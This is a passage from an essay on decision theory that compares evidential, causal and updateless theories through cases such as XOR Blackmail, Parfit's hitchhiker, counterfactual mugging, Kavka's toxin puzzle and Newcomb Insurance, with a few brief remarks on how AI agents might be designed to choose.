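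Weatherson also thinks that his game escapes Ahmed's complaint about Wells. All players know that they would choose Up on heads and that the predictor expects this, and they face no later choice about which their expectations differ. Their beliefs about what the predictor expected on tails may still differ, because those beliefs depend on which option each player expects to choose, but the same is true of players in Newcomb's problem.

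The evidentialist can still reply if we sort people as Ahmed does. Among players who have seen tails, the evidentialists choose Down and get 44, while those who choose Up average 34. Among players who have seen heads, everyone chooses Up, so a difference in winnings cannot show that some chose better than others. She can say that the predictor gave Gallow's followers a better chance of 400 because of what they would have done on tails. Causalists say something similar about one-boxers and the million, but she does not have to accept their excuse in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers there are richer than two-boxers with the same information.

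This makes her position consistent, but it takes away most of the argument's original appeal. "Why ain'cha rich?" was supposed to persuade people who had not already accepted EDT, by pointing to something anyone could see. If the argument compares only the winnings of people who have the same information when they choose, it assumes the standard that causalists reject. Without that restriction, it counts against EDT in Weatherson's game.

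Wells's argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because he treats wealth as a sign of good choices only when people have equal opportunities. By that test, coins and signals is no evidence for or against EDT, because the predictor's guesses on heads favour some players over others. Newcomb Coin Toss also has no counterpart to x. A fair coin determines the box's contents whatever the player does. This is worth $1,000 to her on average, and she can only reduce that average by buying the box or paying the fee. Evidentialists can still dispute whether a loss counts against EDT when it results from two choices that each looked best at the time.

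Weatherson leaves open whether theories that rank policies could use the argument from wealth. On tails, a policy-chooser chooses Up if x is more than 60 and Down if it is less, so she always gets the larger of the two averages. Weatherson mentions Levinstein and Soares as sophisticated defenders of a theory that is not consequentialist in Hammond's sense, and his game gives no reason to think they can't use the argument. He thinks such theories face other objections, especially in cases like MacAskill's bomb, where the agent knows that a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake.

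## A blackmail letter that carries news about its reader

Newcomb Coin Toss has two stages, and in Weatherson's signalling game the best advice for a causalist depends on his version of CDT. Evidentialists also lose money in a simpler problem called XOR Blackmail, where the agent chooses once and causalists agree about what to do. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use it against EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other, but not both".

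A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether the rumour is true, but a greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty has found out. The predictor drafts a letter asking her for $1,000 and forecasts whether she would pay on reading it. The predictor never makes mistakes, and it sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay. The woman has now read the letter, which explains this rule.

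### Why evidentialists pay and causalists refuse

Now that the letter has come, only two combinations are possible. If the woman pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, and would still do so if the predictor had asked for $999,000.

A causalist reasons that paying the predictor won't change whether he has termites. If his probability of termites is p, he expects to lose p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 by paying and p × $1,000,000 by refusing, so he refuses. Since he knows that he will refuse, he can infer from the letter that his house is infested, but he keeps the $1,000. A follower of FDT refuses too, because her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

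Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the causalist's refusal but find his reasoning odd. If someone asked him what would have happened if he had paid, he would answer that he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. His answer implies that a predictor that never errs would have made an error. They think the same mistake leads causalists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causalist can reply that he doesn't expect the predictor to err. He is only working out what his payment would cause, and paying would not change the forecast.

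The evidentialist pays because of a correlation that exists only among people who have received the letter. Suppose a friend tosses two fair coins out of your sight and tells you, truthfully, that exactly one landed heads. If you then see that the first coin landed heads, you know that the second landed tails. Neither coin affected the other, and without your friend's announcement you could have inferred nothing about the second from the first. Likewise, the woman can infer nothing about whether her house has termites from whether she would pay until she learns that the predictor has sent the letter.

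Before any letter arrives, her policy is therefore no evidence about termites, even for an evidentialist. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. The two policies then compare as follows:

| Policy on reading the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

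Beforehand, EDT favours refusing by $990, and an evidentialist would pay up to that amount to bind herself to refuse. Once the letter arrives, EDT favours paying by $999,000. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives payers a slightly larger expected loss, $11,000, because it charges them the $1,000 even when no letter comes. This makes no difference to which policy is better.)

If 10,000 people would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 people in each group have termites, the predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and collects $9.9 million. It also writes to the 100 refusers whose houses are infested, and gets nothing. Being willing to pay changes who receives letters, but not how many people have termites.

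The problem first appeared with larger sums, under the name Evidential Blackmail, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). The victim is an AI system that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force a chief executive to resign and cost the system $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system's behaviour from its source code sends a similar letter, asking for $100 million. If the system follows EDT, it will pay. The expected loss from the possible scandal alone is $600,000, but a policy of paying raises the expected loss to $100.2 million.

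This blackmail is unusual because the predictor makes no threat. It can't infest the house, and it won't do anything to the woman if she refuses. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, anyone who knows she is an evidentialist and can predict her well enough can extract money from her by sending carefully constructed good news.

### Are the payers better off?

The evidentialist's best defence is that she already has the letter. Among people who have received it, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. These people all have the same information, so Ahmed thinks this is the relevant comparison. The average of $10,990 includes people who never received a letter, and she knows she isn't one of them.

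Her figures are correct, but the predictor has chosen whom to write to. It writes to payers only if their houses are sound and to refusers only if their houses are infested. If one hospital admits only mild cases of a disease and another only severe ones, more patients will recover at the first even if its treatment is useless. Similarly, the payers who hold letters are better off because their houses were sound all along, and they have each wasted $1,000.

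By Wells's test, the payers owe their success to their opportunities, not their decisions. Causalists make the same objection to one-boxing, and evidentialists reject it there, but the two cases differ. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers are richer than two-boxers both in the population as a whole and among people with the same information. The predictor puts out more millions when more people are disposed to take one box. Being disposed to pay the blackmailer doesn't keep termites out of anyone's house, so payers are poorer in the population as a whole. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers end up richer can therefore refuse to pay the blackmailer without contradicting herself.

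The evidentialist can still insist that only the comparison among letter-holders matters to her. Weatherson would also warn against treating her group's higher average losses as a refutation. The stronger objection is that nothing she cares about depends on the payment. She would see this herself if she learned whether the house had termites, because keeping her money would then be the better choice under EDT. She would even pay a large sum to avoid an inspection before deciding, just as she would pay not to look inside the opaque box.

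### Does it help to know oneself?

According to the tickle defence, an evidentialist who notices her craving to smoke learns nothing more about her genes by smoking. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in a conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say they chose the blackmail letter over the smoking example because this defence does not work against the letter. The smoking example also requires someone who is unsure of her own desires, while the woman with the letter may know hers perfectly.

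Suppose she is nearly certain that she will pay. Having read the letter, she is then nearly certain that her house is sound, so paying would hardly raise her confidence. But refusing, which she considers barely possible, would mean that the house has termites. Under EDT she therefore pays the $1,000, although she was already almost sure that the house was sound.

She would refuse to pay if she gave paying a probability of zero, because she then couldn't calculate its conditional value. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this rescues EDT. They agree with James Joyce that a theory can't be the right account of rational choice if its followers do well only when someone else has identified the best act and convinced them they will perform it.

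The argument against the tickle defence depends on the guarantee that the letter is true. If the predictor worked only from the woman's beliefs and desires, and sometimes made mistakes, Eells could reply, as he did to Newcomb's problem, that a woman who knew her own beliefs and desires would already know what the predictor had probably forecast, so she would learn little more by refusing. But anyone who rejects his argument in Newcomb's problem will presumably reject it here too, and for them an occasional mistake hardly matters. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time. Then half of the refusers who receive a letter have termites, compared with about one in 9,800 of the payers who receive one. The evidentialist expects to lose about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses.

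### Lewis's charge

Lewis said that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". The proverbial ostrich buries its head in the sand to avoid seeing danger, which makes it no safer. Lewis made the charge about Newcomb's problem, but it fits XOR Blackmail better, since the evidentialist pays to avoid bad news about termites even though paying can't affect whether there are any.

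In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith finds some truth in the charge but also finds it puzzling. It is fine to manage the news about your promotion by working harder, because your work affects whether you get it. It is surprisingly hard to manage the news about an event you can't affect. Suppose you are 70% confident that your candidate lost yesterday's election. You could refuse to read the newspaper, or write a victory headline across the front page, but neither is evidence that he won. EDT therefore recommends neither, and if you are rational you will still be 70% confident that he lost.

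Carlsmith also discusses an example of Ahmed's in which a man wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are often late already, so running might seem to be bad news. But many of those people run because they know they are late. This man knows that he doesn't know the time, and he knows why he is thinking of running, so running gives him no further evidence that he is late, and an evidentialist can run. EDT recommends managing the news about something an agent can't affect only if her act is still evidence about it after she has taken account of everything she knows, including her own reasons. This is less common than critics of EDT sometimes suggest, but it happens in the blackmail case.

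Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed prefers a narrower definition, on which an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, because an evidentialist judges it by the probabilities she has before taking it, and by those probabilities the world is no better if she takes it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this and don't want to argue over the definition. They think EDT gives bad advice because of how it treats news, whether or not that makes it ostrich-like.

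They agree with Lewis's charge but object to his example. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so a critic can't assume that one-boxing is a mistake. Other theories, including FDT, also recommend one-boxing, for reasons that have nothing to do with news. Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory does so because, roughly, it requires an agent to act as she would have wanted to bind herself at the start of her life, before anyone had made predictions about her. A better test would be a case where EDT gives plainly unreasonable advice and these theories don't.

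### Paying to make bad news less reliable

Isaacs and Levinstein give the example of John and the coloured lamp as such a case. A red flash is a 90% reliable sign that the captors' coin landed tails and that they will torture him. Whenever he sees a red flash, he may pay $1 to rig the lamp to flash red in any later round. He can't tell which of the two rounds he is in, and he is sure to decide the same way in both.

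To see why EDT recommends paying, imagine 2,000 prisoners who never pay and 2,000 who always pay when they see red. In each group, the coin lands tails for 1,000 prisoners. Over the two rounds, the average numbers of red flashes are:

| | Coin landed tails | Coin landed heads | Share of red flashes followed by torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Pay on seeing red | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

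The payers see 90 extra red flashes in each column, from prisoners who saw red in the first round and would have seen green in the second if they hadn't rigged the lamp. Because red flashes are much rarer when the coin lands heads, adding the same number to both columns lowers the share that come before torture. When John sees red, his probability of torture is therefore 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. Even if he has to pay in both rounds, paying is worthwhile under EDT as long as he considers torture worse than losing about $60.

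The captors torture 1,000 prisoners in each group. Before the first flash, EDT would therefore advise John against a policy of paying, because the policy would cost him $1.09 on average and leave his chance of torture at 50%. As with the blackmail letter, he changes his mind when he receives a signal whose meaning depends on how he responds.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers the day before they have a migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send them false alarms at random. Each warning is then less worrying, but the customers have just as many migraines. An evidentialist would not buy the false alarms in advance. But if she received a warning and couldn't remember whether she had bought them, she would be glad to learn that she had. John's payment gives him the same kind of good news. It is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round, in which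 case the light he is looking at may be one he rigged.

This case isolates the evidentialist's interest in news, which Newcomb's problem doesn't do. Some people think John's choice now can influence his choice in the other round, just as a player in the twin prisoner's dilemma might influence her twin. Such influence would be a reason to cooperate with a twin, and perhaps to take one box, but it gives John no reason to pay, because all he would gain is another rigged lamp. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar.

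Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR Blackmail also supports Lewis's charge, but that their own example supports it more strongly. Their example requires no predictor with extraordinary powers, since John only has to know how he would behave. He also tampers directly with the signal that worries him, while the woman with the letter responds to what someone else has sent. The tickle defence doesn't help him either, because the important evidence comes from his actual choice, and no earlier craving or other feeling can take its place.

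### Replies for the evidentialist

One possible reply is that John shouldn't reason from the number of red flashes. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, learning something about one's own place in the world, such as "the light is red now", can't by itself change one's probabilities about what the world is like. On this view, all John learns about the world is that the lamp flashes red at least once. The chance of this is 99% if the coin landed tails and 19% if it landed heads, whether or not he pays. His probability of torture is then about 84% in either case, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

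Most philosophers who work on the question reject this thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also change the example so that the thesis no longer matters. The captors toss another fair coin to decide whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that the dim light is red, which is a fact about the world. If he pays, the dim light has a 94.5% chance of being red when the first coin landed tails and a 14.5% chance when it landed heads, so his probability of torture is 94.5 / (94.5 + 14.5), or 86.7%. If he doesn't pay, it is 90%. For readers who think that losing one's memory is itself a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing John's two rounds with twins who are sure to make the same choices.

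An evidentialist might do better by requiring acts to be ratifiable, as Richard Jeffrey proposed. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has finally decided to perform it. If John has decided to pay, he can infer that he made the same decision in any earlier round, so he already has whatever good news the decision brings. Keeping his dollar at the last moment would save him money without changing that news, so paying is not ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the requirement would probably change EDT's advice in their example. They reject it because it sometimes rules out every available act, and they add that they are criticizing EDT in its ordinary form.

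The requirement doesn't help with XOR Blackmail, at least when the predictor is perfect. If the woman decides to pay and then refuses at the last moment, the predictor will have foreseen the refusal, so she must have termites. Paying still looks best after she has decided on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that ratification can't help her. In this respect, the letter is a harder case for evidentialists than the lamp, even though its predictor is far less realistic.

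An evidentialist who chose updatelessly could keep her money in both cases without giving up her conditional probabilities. She would rank policies by the probabilities she had before the letter or the red light, when neither policy was evidence about the termites or the coin. But she would have to apply the same rule when it made her lose money. For example, she would have to pay after losing a coin toss if a policy of paying had looked profitable before the toss.

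## Keeping a costly commitment once the facts are known

Updateless choice sometimes requires an agent to hand over money when she already knows she will get nothing in return. Most people can accept this in the first case below, but far fewer can in the second.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nobody can enforce the deal once they arrive, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether a traveller is lying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. She cares only about her life and her money, so keeping her word has no value to her in itself.

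Once she has reached the city, she keeps the money under either theory. A causalist reasons that the rescue is over and that paying would bring about nothing she wants. An evidentialist asks whether paying would be good news. In the desert it would have been, as a sign that the driver was going to believe her. In the city she already knows that the driver did, so she would learn from paying only that she was $1,000 poorer.

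She can foresee this in the desert. If she knows herself, she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably catch the lie and leave her there. The expected losses are:

- Would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Would not pay, but says she will: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

The difference is $979,010, the same as in the game with both boxes open. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this story also has moral overtones, because a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. The betrayal gives the traveller, as described, no reason to pay, but readers may find it hard to set aside.

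In the desert, EDT and CDT both advise the traveller to bind herself if she can, which would be worth up to $979,010 to her. If she can't, she will be left to die if she follows either theory. According to Schwarz, decision theorists usually respond to such cases by saying that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's. She blackmails him because she knows that paying her will hurt him less than exposure. She would leave him alone if she knew that he would refuse at any cost. On this view, a traveller who would pay the driver is lucky to have that character, but she still wastes $1,000 at the cash machine.

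Yudkowsky and Soares find this hard to believe. Everyone can agree that parents would be delighted to hear that their daughter was the kind of person who pays. They say it would be strange for parents to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. But while the daughter is in the desert, her parents should hope that she would pay. Once they hear that she is safe in the city, they should hope that she keeps the $1,000, if they care only about her life and her money. A causalist's own preferences change at the same point.

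### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a case without the rescue. A perfectly honest predictor tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. She had never heard of the game before and will not meet the predictor again.

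Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if the predictor is perfect, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Paying is still the better policy with an imperfect predictor, as long as its forecasts are right more than 50.5% of the time.

After tails, a causalist refuses to pay because paying would cost him $100 and bring him nothing. An evidentialist also refuses. Paying would be a sign that she would have received $10,000 after heads, but she knows that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, though, either would have paid up to $4,950 to bind themselves to hand over the $100 after tails. An updateless agent hands it over.

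Nesov admits that this seems absurd. Some physicists believe that there are many parallel worlds, and he stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. This prevents a payer from making her choice seem less absurd by hoping that her counterparts in other worlds are collecting the $10,000.

Every hitchhiker who pays the driver is alive, and nearly all of them are alive because they were going to pay. By contrast, people who pay Nesov's predictor have gained nothing from their willingness to pay, and they know this when they pay. The gains go to people who saw heads, whom the predictor never asks for money.

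Readers of Nesov's post have tried to make paying seem more natural. One reader imagines a lottery with a $10,000 prize and only two tickets left. You are away, so a friend buys one for you with his own $100. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would probably feel they owed it to him, but they would also want to keep his friendship, and he would presumably have given them the prize whether or not they were the sort to repay him. The LessWrong forum's summary of the problem mentions Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if such predictors were familiar and regularly made these offers. In that world, though, it is natural to see each payment as the price of later winnings, which Nesov's game does not have.

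A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a better defence of paying, because it needs only a shrewd opponent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and she loses p² dollars. (Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state his honest opinion.) If she shows a low card, Bob's probability falls to zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she always loses 25 cents. So the better policy requires her to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card, in order to lose less when she holds a high one. This has the same structure as the mugging, and hiding a harmless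 card does not seem mad. Organisations that refuse to comment on rumours, true or false, do something similar, although they also have an ordinary reason, since they expect more rumours.

Another variant appears in a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. Someone who would pay in both cases always ends up with $9,900, and someone who would refuse in both always ends up with nothing. This is a good reason to care about what one would have done if things had gone differently. It is a weaker reason to pay Nesov's predictor, because in this variant everyone who would pay in both cases receives the $10,000. An evidentialist could also pay in this variant if she thought that paying after heads was a sign that she would have paid after tails.

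### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

The best-known philosophical argument for paying the driver comes from Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, and it predates updateless choice. Both defended resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan because one adopted it.

McClennen compares the resolute agent with the sophisticated one by standards they share. Both travellers want to live and would like to keep their money. The sophisticated traveller foresees that she would refuse to pay, so she needs someone or something to bind her, which may itself cost money. If she finds nothing, she dies. The resolute traveller truthfully says that she will pay, and then does. She survives without the expense of being bound, and McClennen could not see why rationality should require the more costly method.

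In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a plan that was worth adopting if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay easily meets this condition. If she pays, she is alive and $1,000 poorer, and without the plan she would almost certainly have died in the desert.

This assumes that she can form the plan sincerely. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle casts doubt on that. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. Whether you get the money will be settled before it is time to drink, and you are free to change your mind. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or making a side bet that would cost you a fortune if you didn't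 drink.

Suppose that the million is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 10. The payoffs are then:

| | You intend to drink | You don't intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | 90 | −10 |
| You don't drink | 100 | 0 |

You would like to intend to drink but then not do it. But you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink in the afternoon and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that a rational person who knew this could not form the intention, however much she wanted the money. He held that an intention must be based on reasons for the act, and the million is a reason only for having the intention.

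Gauthier agreed that you can't sincerely intend to drink while planning to change your mind. So he ruled out the payoff of 100, which left 90 for drinking and 0 for never intending to. He therefore thought you should form the intention and then drink, and that when you deliberate the next day, you should consider only acts compatible with your commitment. If you really reason like this, you can form the intention because you expect to judge, when the time comes, that you should drink. The hitchhiker can make her promise in the same way.

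This is a good answer to the charge that resolute choice is psychologically impossible, but it requires that the person would still drink with the million safely in her account, since otherwise her intention is not sincere. At that point Gauthier compares drinking with never having formed the intention, but she can no longer choose never to have formed it. She can only choose between illness and an ordinary afternoon. If she asks why she should consider only acts that fit her commitment, the reply is that she would otherwise have missed the money. That explains why it was good to be such a person at midnight, which Kavka never denied.

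Gauthier's test also separates the hitchhiker from the mugged agent:

| The agent has to | If she does it | If she had never had the policy | Does the act pass Gauthier's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Almost certainly dead | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | A million richer, ill for a day | No million, no illness | Yes |
| Pay the predictor after tails | $100 poorer | No loss | No |
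| Defy a blackmailer who was not deterred | Exposed | Poorer by the hush money | No |

The last row explains the title of Gauthier's paper. He once held that a rational agent should carry out even a failed threat if the threat had been worth making. He later decided that assurances and threats differ, because someone who keeps an assurance has usually already benefited from giving it, while someone who carries out a failed threat only loses by doing so. Under updateless choice there is no such difference. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a blackmailer who predicts whether an AI system would pay and targets it if it would. They hold that the best policy is to refuse even after seeing that the blackmailer has released his virus, and they would build the system to follow that policy.

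Resolute choice also gives no verdict on Nesov's game for a simpler reason. The mugged agent first hears of the game after the toss, so she has no earlier plan to keep. One commenter objects that she could have precommitted only before the coin landed, and that she now knows something her earlier self did not. Another replies that, for a rational agent, "What would you do?" and "What would you like to have precommitted to?" should be the same question. This reply would extend resolute choice to plans that nobody made, so anyone defending the reply has to say what the imaginary planner knew.

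### How far back to go

The same commenter had first suggested taking any action that one's past self would have committed to if it had one's present aims and perfect knowledge. He then noticed that perfect knowledge would include the result of the toss, and a past self who foresaw tails would have refused to pay. So the imagined past self must know the rules of the game and that the predictor is honest, but not how the coin landed. In Nesov's story, the result of the fair toss is the obvious fact to leave out, but most situations have no natural line between the facts to include and those to leave out.

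One could use the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before she observed anything. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless choice then makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. An idealised reasoner can do this because her prior contains every possibility, but real agents often meet situations that had never occurred to them.

Going back further also brings in other predictors. A commenter under Nesov's post invented a rival who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, and p is the probability that it is the rival. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. The rival still matters to an updateless agent who has met Nesov's predictor, because she ranks policies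 by the probabilities she had before the meeting, when the rival may have been just as likely. Other commenters reply that a third predictor, who rewards payers, is about as likely as the rival and cancels it out. They may be right, but whether the agent should hand over her $100 then depends on how likely she once thought it was that she would meet predictors she has never met.

One comment points out that an agent has no reason to pay if her prior never included heads, because her makers built her for a world where the coin had already landed tails. Two agents could then have the same aims and the same present knowledge, yet only the one built before the toss would pay. This may be a sensible way to design machines, but it is an odd account of what is rational for them, since nothing either agent now believes or wants explains the difference.

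### Probabilities that were badly wrong

In ordinary problems, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella after seeing the forecast, an updateless agent acts just as she would if she conditionalised. Relying on her old probabilities changes what she does only when her action in one situation affects what she would get in another. In those cases, mistakes in her old probabilities can leave her worse off, and further evidence may not correct them.

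*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes an agent whose prior gave a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. (UDT stands for "updateless decision theory".) The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. The agent finds herself on Earth, where she can see that there are no lizards. When a predictor asks for $100 after tails, she still refuses, because by her prior the lizards' reward outweighs the $4,950. Even if the prior gave Lizard World only one chance in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion would have the same effect. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world she doesn't yet know, and Demski thinks that a prior broad enough for this will include many possibilities like Lizard World.

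His other example uses a good prior. A week after the mugged agent pays, the predictor returns and asks for another $100. It explains that it is using the same toss and will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, it would have paid her $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that she would pay after tails. The offer is as good by her prior in the hundredth week as in the first, so she keeps paying. Demski expects many readers who approved of the first payment to feel foolish by the hundredth. The odds have not changed, so they may be reacting to the total she has paid, but he takes the reaction seriously.

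One remedy is to revise the prior without conditionalising on what has happened. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, applies this to possibilities the agent had failed to think of, using a game of Chicken. Alice and another driver drive towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The other driver moves first, after predicting Alice's policy. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only he swerves. She plans never to swerve, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. He keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers keep going whatever they predict.

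A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to her plan and crash. An open-minded one corrects the omission from her prior by asking what probability she should have given to reckless drivers at the outset, had she thought of them. She is still updateless, so she follows the policy that the corrected prior favors. If the probability is 20%, never swerving had an expected loss of 2 and swerving for a driver who keeps going had a loss of 1, so she swerves. If it is 5%, never swerving had an expected loss of only 0.5, so she keeps going even though she can see that she will crash.

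Macé and colleagues acknowledge that this has a drawback. A driver who is not reckless can keep going on purpose to put the idea into Alice's head, knowing that she will then swerve. They show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that she follow the best policy, because the closed-minded alternative means ignoring things she now knows she should have considered.

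Demski goes further and suggests that an updateless agent might learn everything eventually. She would rank policies using beliefs based on her observations up to some earlier date, and that date would keep moving forward. She would pay on a recent coin toss but stop paying on it after enough weeks. He offers this to show what is wrong with never learning, and does not claim that rationality requires it. The proposal gives up some of the appeal of updateless choice, because an agent who foresees that she will stop paying would, by her present standards, want to bind herself to continue.

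An imaginary critic in Demski's post replies that an updateless agent departs from the option that now looks best only when her prior gives her a good reason. Demski answers that this is right only if her prior is trustworthy. When philosophers describe a case, they stipulate that the coin is fair, and readers adopt a matching prior. Nobody stipulates the odds for a real agent, who may be unsure which prior she should have had.

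That seems right, but she still needs a way to tell a mistaken prior from bad luck. Macé and colleagues do not try to settle how priors should be set. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them adds that an agent might also revise her prior after reflecting philosophically on that question, and might even discover that there is an objectively correct one. Without an independent standard, someone who would like to keep her $100 can decide that she should have expected tails. This would be hard to do honestly with a fair coin, because paying is the better policy unless heads had a probability below about 1%, but in the cases with lizards and unseen predictors she could defend almost any probability.

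### Coins settled by mathematics

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, which the agent has never worked out and thinks equally likely to be odd or even. To show that it didn't pick a digit to suit itself, the predictor could ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then use the digit of pi in that position.

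After an ordinary toss, the payer can say that the coin might have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been different, so here she gives up $100 for a prize she could never have won. An ideal reasoner, who knew all of mathematics from the start, would have seen that a policy of paying was certain to lose money, and would refuse. An agent who had not calculated the digit would have valued the policy at thousands of dollars, and if she is updateless about mathematics too, she pays even after checking the digit herself. Some people find this acceptable for the trillionth digit, but hardly anyone would pay because the second decimal place of pi, which is 4, might have been odd. Yet the only relevant difference between the digits seems to be how easily people can find them out.

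A defender can say that the agent should go back to what she believed before she did the calculation. Soto thinks this creates a dilemma about whether to calculate at all. An agent who expects to play has a reason not to work out the digit, since knowing it might stop her from following the policy she now prefers, but she also has many reasons to learn mathematics, most of which she cannot foresee. The same conflict arises for every fact, mathematical or not. Soto considers whether she could learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, but objects that this decision would itself depend on everything she had learned. If it did not, she would be updateless again, with the same difficulty about where to start.

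Soto argues against the hope that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict with one another by being updateless. He thinks being updateless could make matters worse. In a game of Chicken between two updateless agents, each may want to commit, before it learns anything about the other, to never swerving, because an agent that learns first may end up giving way. If each thinks the other is likely to swerve, both commit and they crash.

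## Two-step problems in which causal decision theory contradicts its own plan

A causalist who would have paid to bind himself to one-boxing can still defend taking both boxes later, because the predictor has acted in the meantime. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes a problem in which this defence is unavailable, because the agent makes two choices after the predictor has finished and learns nothing between them except what he himself has chosen. CDT still recommends choices that together form a plan it rejects.

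### Newcomb Insurance

In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent takes one box or both. Then, before he looks inside, he must bet on whether the predictor foresaw his choice correctly. If he bets that it was right, he wins $25 or loses $75. If he bets that it was wrong, he wins $75 or loses $25. He therefore has four plans:

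| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan with a "right" bet pays $50 less, in both columns, than one of the plans with a "wrong" bet. An agent who takes one box and bets "right" wins his bet if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. If he instead takes both boxes and bets "wrong", he wins in the same circumstances, but he ends up $50 better off whether he wins or loses. Similarly, taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". A causalist who could choose a whole plan at once would therefore never bet "right".

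But he has to choose one step at a time. If he is a sophisticated chooser, he starts with the bet. By then his choice of boxes is in the past, and he treats it as evidence about the forecast, as anyone else would. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the bets are worth:

- Bet "right": 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24
- Bet "wrong": 0.01 × $75 − 0.99 × $25 = −$24

So he will bet "right", and would do so with any predictor that he thought more than 75% reliable.

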